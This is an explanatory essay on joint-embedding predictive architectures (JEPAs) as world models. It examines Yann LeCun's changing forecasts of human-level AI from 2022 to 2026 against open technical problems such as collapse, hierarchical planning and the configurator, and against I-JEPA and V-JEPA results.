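# Timeline Claims for Joint-Embedding World Models, 2022 to 2026

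## Joint-embedding world models and the parts of a timeline claim

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a neural-network design that predicts an abstract representation of what comes next, instead of the next image or word. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed it in 2022 as the core of a machine that could understand the physical world and plan its actions there. LeCun and some colleagues believe that human-level AI needs something of this kind, and that larger language models alone will not get there. Their estimates of how long it will take range from "decades" to "five to ten years" if all goes well. These forecasts come with conditions, which mostly concern parts of the proposed machine that do not work yet.

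### How a JEPA learns

Take two frames of a video, $x$ now and $y$ a moment later. An encoder, which is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, converts $x$ into a representation $s_x$. A second encoder, which may or may not share its weights with the first, converts $y$ into $s_y$. A third network, the predictor, receives $s_x$ and outputs a guess at $s_y$. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between the guess and the actual $s_y$. In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) wrote this distance as

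$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big),$$

where $D$ is typically a squared difference and $z$ is an extra input standing for whatever $x$ leaves undecided. LeCun's illustration is a car approaching a fork. The representations can hold the car's position, heading and speed and omit the trees by the road, while $z$ is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. Several recent models leave $z$ out and predict a single future.

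The loss does not require a representation to contain any information about its input. If both encoders and the predictor output the same vector $c$ for every input, the loss is $\lVert c - c\rVert^2 = 0$ for every pair of frames, however different the frames are. This is called collapse, where training has reached the lowest possible loss but the network cannot tell one scene from another. The loss favors collapse long before the encoder becomes constant, because multiplying every representation and prediction by 0.1 reduces the squared loss a hundredfold without improving the predictions. A JEPA has this problem because it produces its own target, unlike a network that outputs a predicted frame, which has to match the frame the camera recorded.

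So every JEPA needs some device against collapse. The main families are these:

- Contrastive methods also train on mismatched pairs and push their representations apart.
- Distillation methods make one encoder a slowly moving average of the other and block the training signal from passing through it.
- Regularised methods add a penalty when the representations in a batch vary too little or their components duplicate one another.
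- Frozen-encoder methods reuse an encoder from earlier training and train only the predictor.
- Inverse-dynamics methods require that a small network can recover an action from the representations before and after it.

LeCun prefers regularisation. In their lecture notes, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) argue that contrastive training scales badly because the number of mismatched examples it needs can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Distillation works well in practice, but in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) listed as its disadvantage that "we don't completely understand why it works". The newest regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a bell curve. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026)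 trained a 15-million-parameter JEPA on a single graphics processor in a few hours, using only the prediction loss and this penalty. Their method has one weight to tune, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

Performance can depend heavily on the penalties. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA to navigate between two rooms separated by a randomly placed wall. Their best version reached the goal in 97% of trials, and the variance and covariance penalties each accounted for about 50 points. Without the inverse-dynamics term, success fell to 1%, which they attributed to spurious correlations. A plausible explanation is that the wall is fixed within an episode but differs between episodes, so an encoder that records only the wall can predict perfectly and satisfy the variance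 penalty while omitting the agent. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most remedies protect overall statistics such as variance and rank, which a representation can preserve while losing the particular facts that actions change.

### From prediction to planning

Add an action to the predictor's inputs and the JEPA becomes a world model: from the present state and a proposed action it predicts the next state. A machine can then plan by optimisation. It encodes the present scene, encodes a picture of the goal, and searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to the goal:

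$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat s_H - s_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat s_t = \mathrm{Pred}(\hat s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

In a simple example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and has three moves, each −1, 0 or +1, to reach a goal at position 2. The representation is the position, and the predictor has learned that a move adds to it. The search scores each of the 27 possible sequences by the squared distance between its final position and the goal. The sequence (+1, +1, +1) ends at 3 and scores 1, while (+1, 0, −1) ends at 0 and scores 4. Three sequences end at 2 and score 0: (+1, +1, 0), (+1, 0, +1) and (0, +1, +1). The search returns one of these, though nobody has rewarded the agent for reaching 2 or demonstrated the route. Adding up the unsquared distance to the goal after every move breaks the tie. The three plans then score 1, 2 and 3, so the search chooses the one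 that arrives soonest. Terver and colleagues found that scoring plans by a sum over all moves outperformed scoring only the final position by 8% in their two-room task.

If the same agent had a collapsed encoder, all 27 sequences would get the same score, zero, and the search could not choose between them. Milder defects are harder to spot. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares three standard remedies for collapse (a moving-average target, the variance-covariance penalty VICReg, and LeWorldModel's bell-curve penalty) on a task with cups. All three avoided collapse, but all three mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the representation space. A search for actions that stand a cup upright may therefore end with a cup on its side. Avoiding collapse does not guarantee meaningful distances, and a forecast that depends on planning requires both.

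Real motor commands are continuous, so no one can list them all. Maes and colleagues use a sampling search that draws many random action sequences, keeps the best, draws the next batch near those, and repeats. The machine carries out only the first few actions before it observes the scene again and replans, because prediction errors accumulate with each imagined step. If the agent on the line slips and is still at 0 after its first move, a new search with two moves left returns (+1, +1).

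Replanning helps much less with long tasks. LeCun's usual example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, which no one could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. The proposed solution is hierarchical planning, in which a coarse plan (get to the airport, catch a flight) supplies subgoals for more detailed plans. The 2022 design called for this but left open how to learn it.

### Predicting pixels and predicting text

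A video generator can also serve as a world model by predicting the next frames directly. LeCun objects that the world is only partly predictable, yet a generative model has to fill in every detail, even the leaves on the trees. If a car turns left half the time and right half the time, the single frame with the lowest squared error shows a faint car in both positions. This argument has weakened because modern generators sample one sharp future at a time. The argument that generating video takes too much computation has held up better. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-planning model from Meta, is still slow for a robot arm, but the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it plans each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels under comparable conditions.

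Text is different because the vocabulary is finite. A language model can give every possible next token (a word or piece of one) its own probability, so it never has to average two futures. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, grants that generative prediction "works great for text". The case against relying on it rests partly on an error formula in the 2025 slides: if each token has probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 0.005% for 1,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one. A model that checks and revises its work breaks both assumptions, so the formula cannot support a general conclusion against language models.

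LeCun also argues from data. According to the Brown slides, a four-year-old has taken in about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes through the optic nerves, slightly more than the $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes of text used to train a typical large language model. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so equal byte counts need not mean equal information. Even if the comparison holds, it supports learning from video by any method, including pixel prediction, so the case for a JEPA still depends on the separate argument about irrelevant detail.

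### Who makes the forecasts, and about what

The people behind these claims are a small, overlapping group. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and holds a post at New York University, and much of the JEPA work came from the university and from FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory. Meta called its research goal "AMI", for advanced machine intelligence, and in December 2025 LeCun co-founded a company in Paris under that name, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun said he made the move because he wanted to build world models and was convinced that large language models are a dead end. The two-room study, which he co-authored, still appeared under the names of FAIR and the university in February 2026. Forecasts from these three institutions are therefore not independent estimates, and the later ones come from the co-founder of a company that sells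 the approach.

LeCun uses "human-level AI" to mean machines as good as humans in every domain where humans are good. He rejects the more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He explained in a Paris talk in February 2025 that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", according to Language Log's transcript in *AMI not AGI?*. Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive of AMI Labs, also opposes the term, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026).

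LeCun and three co-authors have since made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that evolution fitted people to the tasks survival demanded and left them poor at most others. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write; people call him good at chess because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had objected that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that actual brains have little of any of these and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since they idealise different things, and their dispute over the word "general"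 doesn't change any forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The objection to the phrase also doesn't express doubt about the outcome, since the Brown slides call the phrase meaningless and, a few lines later, say there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because checking it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. LeCun's phrase "every domain where humans are good" fails their test for the same reason. They propose instead superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do", and would measure it by how fast it picks up new tasks. That is a different target and could be reached in a different year. LeCun's talks also include simpler targets, such as clearing a dinner table without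 prior training or learning to drive in 20 hours of practice. Anyone could check these, but a machine might manage both and still trail people in many other domains.

### The four parts of a timeline claim

A timeline claim, a statement of when some named capability will arrive, has four parts when someone spells it out fully:

1. the target, meaning the capability and some way to recognise it;
2. the starting date from which the years count;
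3. the condition on which the date depends;
4. the confidence the speaker places in it.

The claim "human-level AI within a decade if things go well" includes a target, though one with no agreed test, but omits the starting date. Listeners will count from the day of the remark, which puts the deadline at 2032 for a speaker in 2022 and at 2035 for the same words in 2025. A speaker who repeats the claim every year postpones the deadline by a year each time, so it never arrives. The decade might also start with the first adequate funding, or with the first world model that works, in which case it may not have begun.

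The condition does not specify what has to go well. In LeCun's case, "things" could mean the research agenda of the Paris talk: world models learned from sensory input, lasting memory, planning (possibly hierarchical), reasoning, and safety by design. It could as easily mean money, or other laboratories' willingness to set language models aside. If a speaker names the milestones in advance, outsiders can check them years before the deadline. Otherwise, the speaker can wait until the deadline has passed and attribute a miss to whichever thing went badly.

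The sentence also does not state a confidence level, and the "if" can mislead readers about how likely success is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of success within the decade at 80% if things go well and 5% if they do not, and thinks there is a one in four chance that they will go well. The overall probability is $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.05$, or about 24%. That forecaster can honestly say "within a decade if things go well" while putting the odds at roughly three to one against success within the decade.

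## 2022: the proposal and its unsolved problems

LeCun's June 2022 position paper is the best guide to what would have to "go well". It describes a whole machine with the JEPA at its centre, and LeCun openly acknowledges in it that nobody knows how to build some of the parts. He offered the paper as a vision for comment, and it reports no experiments.

### Six modules and two ways of acting

Suppose a household robot has to carry a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room. In LeCun's design six modules share the work:

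- The perception module turns camera images into a representation of the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts which states would follow from a proposed series of actions, and fills in what the sensors missed.
- The cost module gives each state, actual or predicted, a single number for how bad it is.
- The actor proposes actions, improves them and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
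- The short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand.

Goals enter through the cost module, which adds up two kinds of term:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The designers fix the intrinsic costs $\mathrm{IC}_i$, such as damage or a low battery. LeCun does not allow later training to alter them, because he wants to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ belong to a trainable part, the critic, which retrieves a past state and the cost that followed it from memory, and learns to predict that cost from the state. With a good critic, the machine can anticipate a flat battery without running the world model all the way to that point. The configurator chooses the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. A large weight on a term for the bottle's distance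 from the dining table makes the robot fetch the bottle, and shifting the weight to the battery term makes it go to the charger.

The machine can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Mode-1, a policy network maps the current state straight to an action without using the world model. Mode-2 is the planning by optimisation described above, in which the actor proposes action sequences and the cost module scores them. This planning is slow, and because the design has only one world-model engine, the machine can deliberate about only one task at a time. LeCun proposes training the policy network to reproduce the actions Mode-2 arrived at, so that with practice the machine can do a task without deliberating, as a driver learns to change gear without thinking.

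### Why the planning has to be hierarchical

Even with a perfect world model, Mode-2 would struggle with long tasks. Take the agent on the line from the earlier example, with its three possible moves, and give it 100 steps instead of three. If it plans all 100 at once, it has $3^{100}$ sequences to choose from. Now suppose it first chooses ten sub-goals in a row, with three options for each, and then plans the ten moves leading to each sub-goal separately. The counts are

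$$3^{100}\approx 5\times 10^{47}\qquad\text{against}\qquad 3^{10}+10\times 3^{10}=649{,}539.$$

A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would take more than $10^{31}$ years to finish the first job and less than a millisecond to finish the second.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of hierarchy, because a planner doesn't have to check every sequence. On a line, thousands of routes pass through the same position, and a method that stores only the best route to each position needs 30,000 one-step predictions. But this method depends on routes meeting, which they almost never do in a representation made of hundreds of continuous numbers. The planner then has to use sampling or follow gradients, and either can settle on a poor plan.

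LeCun's proposed answer is the hierarchical JEPA, or H-JEPA. A lower JEPA makes short-term predictions from a detailed representation. A higher one takes that representation as input, extracts a coarser one and predicts further ahead. For example, a driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds, but must ignore the path to predict the arrival time for the whole trip. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a February 2022 preview of the proposal, uses the example of a cook making crêpes. The top level predicts that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, and ladle the batter into a pan, while the bottom level predicts hand movements millisecond by millisecond.

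The levels are linked because a high-level "action" is a condition that the lower level has to bring about, such as the ingredients being properly mixed. A cost module measures how far the lower-level state is from meeting that condition, and the lower level searches for movements that reduce this cost. This works only if the top level picks good sub-goals. If it picks one on the far side of a wall, the lower level will fail to reach it. LeCun calls the top-down procedure greedy and suggests optimising both levels together, which would catch such mistakes but require more searching.

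Hierarchy should also help with uncertainty. If each step can turn out $k$ ways, a plan of $t$ steps has $k^t$ possible outcomes. With two outcomes per step, that is about $10^{30}$ over 100 steps but only 1,024 over ten coarse steps. The reduction is this large only if a coarse step has no more possible outcomes than a fine one, which depends on whether the higher encoder has learned which details to leave out.

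### The open problems, and six milestones

The first item on LeCun's list of open problems is whether anyone can build an H-JEPA and train it from video. In his introduction, he promises "possible solutions" to three challenges: learning by observation, reasoning in a way compatible with gradient-based training, and planning hierarchically. But later in the paper he calls hierarchical planning largely unsolved, and The Decoder, reporting on a 2022 talk, wrote that he had no solution for it yet.

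Preventing collapse means keeping as much information as possible in the representation, but nobody knows how to measure the information in a long list of continuous numbers. LeCun explained the difficulty in a September 2022 ZDNET interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*. The VICReg penalty makes the components of a representation vary and removes the correlations between them. But two components that trace out a spiral can be uncorrelated even though a single quantity, the position along the spiral, determines both. They then satisfy the penalty while holding only half the information they appear to hold.

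The variable $z$, which represents what can't be determined about the future from the present, can cause a different kind of collapse. If $z$ is as long as $s_y$, the representation the network has to predict, the predictor can ignore the scene and copy $z$ to its output. For every possible future, including absurd ones, some value of $z$ then gives zero error. Preventing this requires limiting how much information $z$ can hold, by making it discrete, short, sparse or noisy. LeCun wrote that it wasn't clear which would work best. He also had no mechanism for cycling through alternative values of $z$, as people cycle between interpretations of an ambiguous drawing of a cube.

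Searching for actions by gradient may also fail when a small change in an action causes a large jump in its outcome. It is unclear how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it must learn by acting. LeCun calls the workings of the short-term memory "somewhat fuzzy". He calls the configurator, which has to break a task into sub-goals, "the most mysterious" part, and leaves how it could learn to do this for future work.

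These gaps correspond to six milestones. LeCun sets no criteria for meeting them, so the tests below are based on each part's function in the design.

1. **Learning from video without collapse.** A network learns from raw video, without labels, a representation that keeps what a planner needs: which objects are present, that hidden ones still exist, that unsupported ones fall. According to Meta AI, babies grasp the last of these at around nine months. The same training recipe should work on new footage without retuning.
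2. **Predicting the effects of actions.** Given a proposed series of actions, the model predicts the result well enough for a robot to complete tasks it never practised, in places and with objects it has not seen, after a modest amount of interaction.
3. **Handling uncertainty.** Where several things could happen, the model produces the plausible outcomes and few impossible ones, and the planner makes use of them. A car slows at a junction because another driver might not stop.
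4. **Hierarchical planning.** The machine learns its own intermediate levels, with no human-written menu of sub-tasks, and completes long tasks at which single-level planning with an equally good world model fails.
5. **Lasting memory.** The machine records a change, such as the bottle's move to the dining room, leaves its other records intact, and uses the new one in a plan made long after the event has left its view.
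6. **A configurator that sets goals.** Faced with an unfamiliar complex task, the machine chooses the sub-goals and adjusts its own perception, world model and costs to pursue them, without an engineer doing this for each task.

The milestones build on one another. A planner can't do better than the predictions it searches through, and a configurator has little to configure until planning works. Even impressive progress on prediction and planning is therefore little help in estimating when a configurator will work.

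There is also no guarantee that six is enough. LeCun had given a similar list in May, in a Facebook post that Choe's *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022) reproduces. It included observation, action, unpredictability and hierarchical planning but neither memory nor a configurator, though Meta had already previewed both. Choe thought the post neglected evolution and the role of the body, and doubted whether objective functions and optimisation can describe all of intelligence. If that doubt is justified, a machine could pass every test above and still lack some part of intelligence that no one has listed.

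### What LeCun said about timing

The position paper's main text gives no date for human-level AI. LeCun writes that world models are arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI "over the next decades", and that it will "probably take many years" to deal with the unforeseen obstacles to building a working machine. Meta AI had also used the phrase "over the next decades" in February, and said the endeavour had "no guarantees of success".

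In the May post LeCun explained why he gave no date. He wrote that researchers were making progress and that some of the missing concepts might be around the corner, such as a more general form of self-supervised learning (learning by predicting hidden parts of the input). But nobody knew how many concepts were missing, so "we can't predict how long it's going to take". Hypothetically, if each concept took three years and they had to come one after another, two missing concepts would take six years and ten would take thirty. This uncertainty rules out a precise date but not a rough range, and LeCun gave a loose lower bound when he added that the solution was "not just around the corner".

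In early 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun called learning by filling in the blanks "our best shot" but said it wasn't clear whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only cat-level intelligence. He also said nobody had really succeeded in training a machine to represent the visual world just from video. In September, he acknowledged to ZDNET that training world models with a JEPA might run into obstacles "that we can't surmount". He also agreed that self-driving cars that learn how the world works, instead of relying on hand-engineered rules, lay beyond most investors' time horizon, and the question was whether people would lose patience or money first.

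In Episode 11 of Meta's company podcast *Boz to the Future*, released in July 2022, LeCun called getting machines to learn more like humans and animals the big challenge of the next decade. The Decoder reported much the same from his talk. Calling this a challenge for the decade is not a forecast that it will be solved by then.

A speech at New York University in which LeCun reportedly put human-level machines "decades" away can also mislead, because it dates from April 2017. Castellanos (2017) reported it for the Wall Street Journal on 6 April in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*. "Decades" is her paraphrase; she quotes him as saying "still quite far". An undated excerpt on the website OODA Loop includes a more specific prediction, that no secretive company would come up with a solution in five years. That prediction had held when the five years ended in April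 2022.

Two decades from LeCun's 2017 speech end in 2037. Misdating the speech to 2022 moves the end to 2042 and makes him look five years more pessimistic than his words implied. The baseline for 2022 is that he refused to name a date but believed the answer wasn't close.

### How old the ideas are

LeCun's critics had a different complaint, that little in the proposal was new. The most persistent of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-director of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Switzerland. In replies that ZDNET printed alongside the interview, he said that his own papers, going back to 1990, contain most of what LeCun lists as his main original contributions. He has also claimed that the JEPA is essentially his 1992 method, predictability maximisation, which learns to classify inputs so that the classes are as specific as possible but still predictable from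 related inputs. In a reply reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, LeCun joked that he had invented everything, because in high school he wrote down $f(x)=0$ and every theory is a special case of it.

The joke makes a fair point about very general schemes, but it doesn't settle whether the 1992 method is one of those or a close relative of the JEPA. The answer hardly matters for the timeline. In the position paper, LeCun traces the first joint-embedding network trained without mismatched pairs to Sue Becker and Geoffrey Hinton, also in 1992. He told ZDNET that he claimed no priority for most of the paper, and he traced its planning method to the "late '50s, early '60s", before Schmidhuber's work. Engineers then had equations that gave a rocket's next state from its current state and thrust. They simulated a sequence of commands, measured how far the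 rocket ended up from its target, and adjusted the commands to reduce the distance. Mode-2 uses the same loop with a learned model in place of the equations.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, raised a separate objection in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022). He argued that LeCun's criticisms of current AI repeated Marcus's own 2018 paper, which LeCun had dismissed as "mostly wrong". This objection is about who first saw the problem and doesn't affect how long the solution will take.

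Defending himself to ZDNET, LeCun said that having an idea is a long way from getting it to work on a toy problem, then on a real one, then explaining why it works, then deploying it. By that standard, the H-JEPA of 2022 was still an idea, with no experiment behind it. His commitment to the approach was also recent. Until about 2020 he had favoured models that generate the missing video, and MIT Technology Review's *Yann LeCun has a Bold New Vision For The Future of AI* (2022) describes how he gave up on predicting frames pixel by pixel after his progress stalled.

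People have known how to plan with a model since the rocket age, yet machines still can't plan a trip across town from what they see. This could mean that the remaining difficulty is deep, but old ideas sometimes succeed suddenly. By LeCun's account, control theorists had the mathematics of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, around 1960, but nobody realised until about 1980 that it could train a network of many layers, and nobody made it work until the mid-1980s. Likewise, neural networks that learned the whole task from data didn't overtake hand-engineered computer vision until 2012, though LeCun had advocated that approach for years before it was practical on large problems.

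I think the pessimistic reading fits the later milestones better, and the hopeful one the earlier ones.

Regularised training for joint-embedding networks dates only from about 2021, and video is plentiful, so more computing power could plausibly help such networks learn much more by watching. Hierarchical planning had a few working precursors by 2022, including Director, which learned its hierarchy through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). LeCun had no method for training the configurator, so there was nothing to scale up with more computing power.

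## 2023 and 2024: from "decades" to "five to ten years"

LeCun declined to name a date in 2022, but gave five estimates between December 2023 and December 2024. The apparent drop over those twelve months, from decades to perhaps five years until human-level AI, may reflect the questions people asked him more than any change in what he expected, because "decades" was a reporter's word and five years was a best case.

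### December 2023 and March 2024: two minimum times

In December 2023 Meta was marking the tenth anniversary of FAIR. Newsio (2023) reproduces a CNBC report that LeCun told an anniversary event that current systems were decades away from "some semblance of sentience" and the common sense to do more than summarise text. This is the reporter's paraphrase. Sentience is also an unusual target, since a machine might match people in every domain without being sentient.

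LeCun's own claim was much weaker. He explained on LinkedIn that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", as quoted in DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). He was contradicting Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had recently said that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people in less than five years. LeCun's statement would be true whether human-level AI takes six years or several decades. He also pointed out that Huang had chips to sell: "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons." That is a reason to distrust Huang's forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

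At the same event, LeCun said that "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI would probably come years before human-level AI. Reaching that level could have been a useful early sign, but he gave no test for it. In other remarks to CNBC, which Citi Newsroom quotes, he said the field was "missing something really big" even for dog-level intelligence. His evidence was that AI can't load a dishwasher, but dogs can't either, so the example doesn't show that AI falls short of dog-level intelligence.

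The Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024) described LeCun in February as certain that machines would get there eventually, on a timeline that "may be a lot longer than most researchers think". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he said human-level AI would arrive through gradual progress and not as a single event. It would need to learn from video how the world works, have a large memory, reason and plan, plan hierarchically, and be configurable for different situations. He said getting all of this to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because there were many problems "that we have not encountered" and nobody could tell whether they had easy solutions.

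This list includes all six milestones from 2022 except handling uncertainty. The March statement therefore has a fairly clear target, a starting date and some indication of confidence, making it the most complete timeline claim of the two years. LeCun was vaguer about the intermediate steps. When Fridman asked about future versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, LeCun said he hoped they would eventually plan and have a world model. He couldn't say when, because a few breakthroughs had to come first.

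LeCun also mentioned hardware, which his dated forecasts leave out. He said computers might match the processing power of the human brain "in the next couple of decades", and that scale was "necessary but not sufficient". If human-level AI needed as much computation as a brain, this alone could delay it beyond 2034, though LeCun did not make that claim. When asked whether the goal required new hardware, he said it did if the machines were to be everywhere, because present chips use far too much power. This suggests that hardware would limit how widely people could use such machines, but that the first one might arrive earlier.

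LeCun gave no date in his lecture at Harvard on 28 March. His slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), list "major advances" still missing before machines reach even animal intelligence, and state that machines will eventually surpass people in all domains.

### Autumn 2024: thousands of days, or a decade

In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, noted that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under 14. Elon Musk had suggested 2026. LeCun thought such talk was probably premature, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*. The same Journal article said LeCun had replied in May to a departing OpenAI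 researcher who was worried about controlling superhuman machines. LeCun wrote that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

That was harsh, coming two years after he published his own design, and it shows how much his tone depended on whom he was answering. In March he had told Fridman, who was sympathetic, that he saw a path towards potentially human-level intelligence and hadn't been so excited about the field's direction for ten years.

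In October he presented the design from his 2022 paper at the Hudson Forum. He said it would be "years before we can get everything here to work, if not a decade", and added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, kept asking him how long it would take. TechCrunch covered the talk in *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’*, whose headline put human-level AI perhaps ten years away. The article also reports that he later said it could be "years to decades" away, but Digital Watch's account of the talk, *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, gave the figure as "at least a decade".

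The retelling omits the possibility, allowed for in LeCun's sentence, that it could take less than a decade. Both versions also leave out what the estimate referred to. "Everything here" meant the parts of his design, which could all work in a machine that was still much less capable than a person. LeCun had made this distinction in March, when he told Fridman that systems would learn from video how the world works but would take "quite a while" to reach human scale and performance.

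LeCun's estimate and Altman's overlap more than their public quarrel would suggest. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, which fits LeCun's "years, if not a decade". LeCun conceded this at the CES trade show in January 2025. ETCentric's *CES* quotes his response to Altman's thousands of days as "I agree. The question is, how many thousands?" He could dismiss Musk's prediction of 2026 as premature and still accept the longer end of Altman's range. He and Altman disagreed about the method, as LeCun expected any success to come from world models.

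In November 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI could take 5 to 10 years if everything goes great. Of his estimates from these two years, this is the one people are most likely to repeat without its condition, which is demanding. If "everything" means the six milestones, and each independently has a 70% chance of going well, the chance that all six go well is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. The milestones probably aren't independent, because one good idea about learning representations would help several of them at once. That would raise the figure, though it would still be well below 70%.

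LeCun said in 2023 that cat-level AI would come years before human-level AI. If so, human-level AI in late 2029, the early end of the range, would require a cat-level machine by about 2027. Outsiders could check whether one existed by then, but without an agreed test for cat-level intelligence, people could argue about that too.

On 19 December 2024, LeCun briefed the UN Security Council. According to the official record, UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said there is "no question" that AI will at some point match and surpass human intellectual capabilities. He added, "That will not happen tomorrow. Probably over the next decade or two", and the second sentence goes on to describe such superintelligent systems doing people's bidding. It is slightly unclear whether "decade or two" refers to when the systems will arrive or when they will do people's bidding, but the timing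 is much the same because they have to exist first. This target is harder than November's because it includes surpassing people, and LeCun attached no condition about things going well.

### What I-JEPA and V-JEPA learned

If LeCun did become more hopeful, the reason may be that his colleagues were getting JEPAs to work on real images and video. I-JEPA, from January 2023, handles still photographs. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), researchers at Meta and three academic institutions hid four large blocks of each picture, each covering 15% to 20% of it. One encoder received only the rest of the picture, and a predictor used its output and the positions of the hidden blocks to predict their representations. A second encoder received the whole picture and produced the target representations. The researchers used distillation to prevent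 collapse.

I-JEPA was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. In the test, a simple classifier was trained on the frozen encoder's output to name the main object in each picture. I-JEPA reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a masked autoencoder (MAE) of the same size, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. A higher-resolution version reached 81.1%, level with the 81.0% of iBOT, a strong method that depends on hand-designed distortions of the training images. Training the 79.3% model took 16 graphics processors less than 72 hours, under a tenth of the computation that MAE needed.

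In the comparison most relevant to LeCun's argument, the researchers trained similar networks to predict either representations or pixels, then gave the classifier only 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 pictures per category. Predicting representations gave 66.9% accuracy and predicting pixels gave 40.7%, although the pixel network had trained for longer. This is good evidence that a JEPA can learn the content of a picture more easily by ignoring detail.

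Other results were less favourable. MAE counted the objects in simple synthetic scenes more accurately than I-JEPA, by 90.5% to 86.7%, and the two tied at judging distance. A robot setting a table needs to know how many plates there are, so some of the detail a JEPA leaves out may be worth keeping. I-JEPA needed no labels, but its performance depended heavily on which parts of the picture the researchers chose to hide. A smaller model scored 54.2% with the four large blocks, and no more than 20.2% with any of three other ways of hiding parts of the image.

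V-JEPA applied the same idea to video in early 2024. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, trained it on about 2 million public videos, in clips of roughly three seconds. They hid about 90% of each clip, covering the same regions in every frame so that the network couldn't simply copy a patch from a neighbouring moment. Again they froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on top. These are the accuracies for their largest model and two of the models they compared it with:

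| Model | What it learned from | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something-v2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | video, predicting representations | 81.9% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| VideoMAE | video, predicting pixels | 79.8% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| DINOv2 | still images | 83.4% | 50.6% | 86.2% |

Kinetics-400 tests whether a model can identify the action in a clip, but the objects in view often reveal the answer. For example, a swimming pool suggests swimming. Something-Something-v2 removes most of these clues, so a model has to follow the movement, such as whether a hand pushes an object left or right. V-JEPA beat DINOv2 on Something-Something-v2 by more than 21 points. It also outperformed three earlier video models when labels were scarce. With about 48 labelled clips per category, it scored 54.0% on the same test, while the best of the three scored 42.9%.

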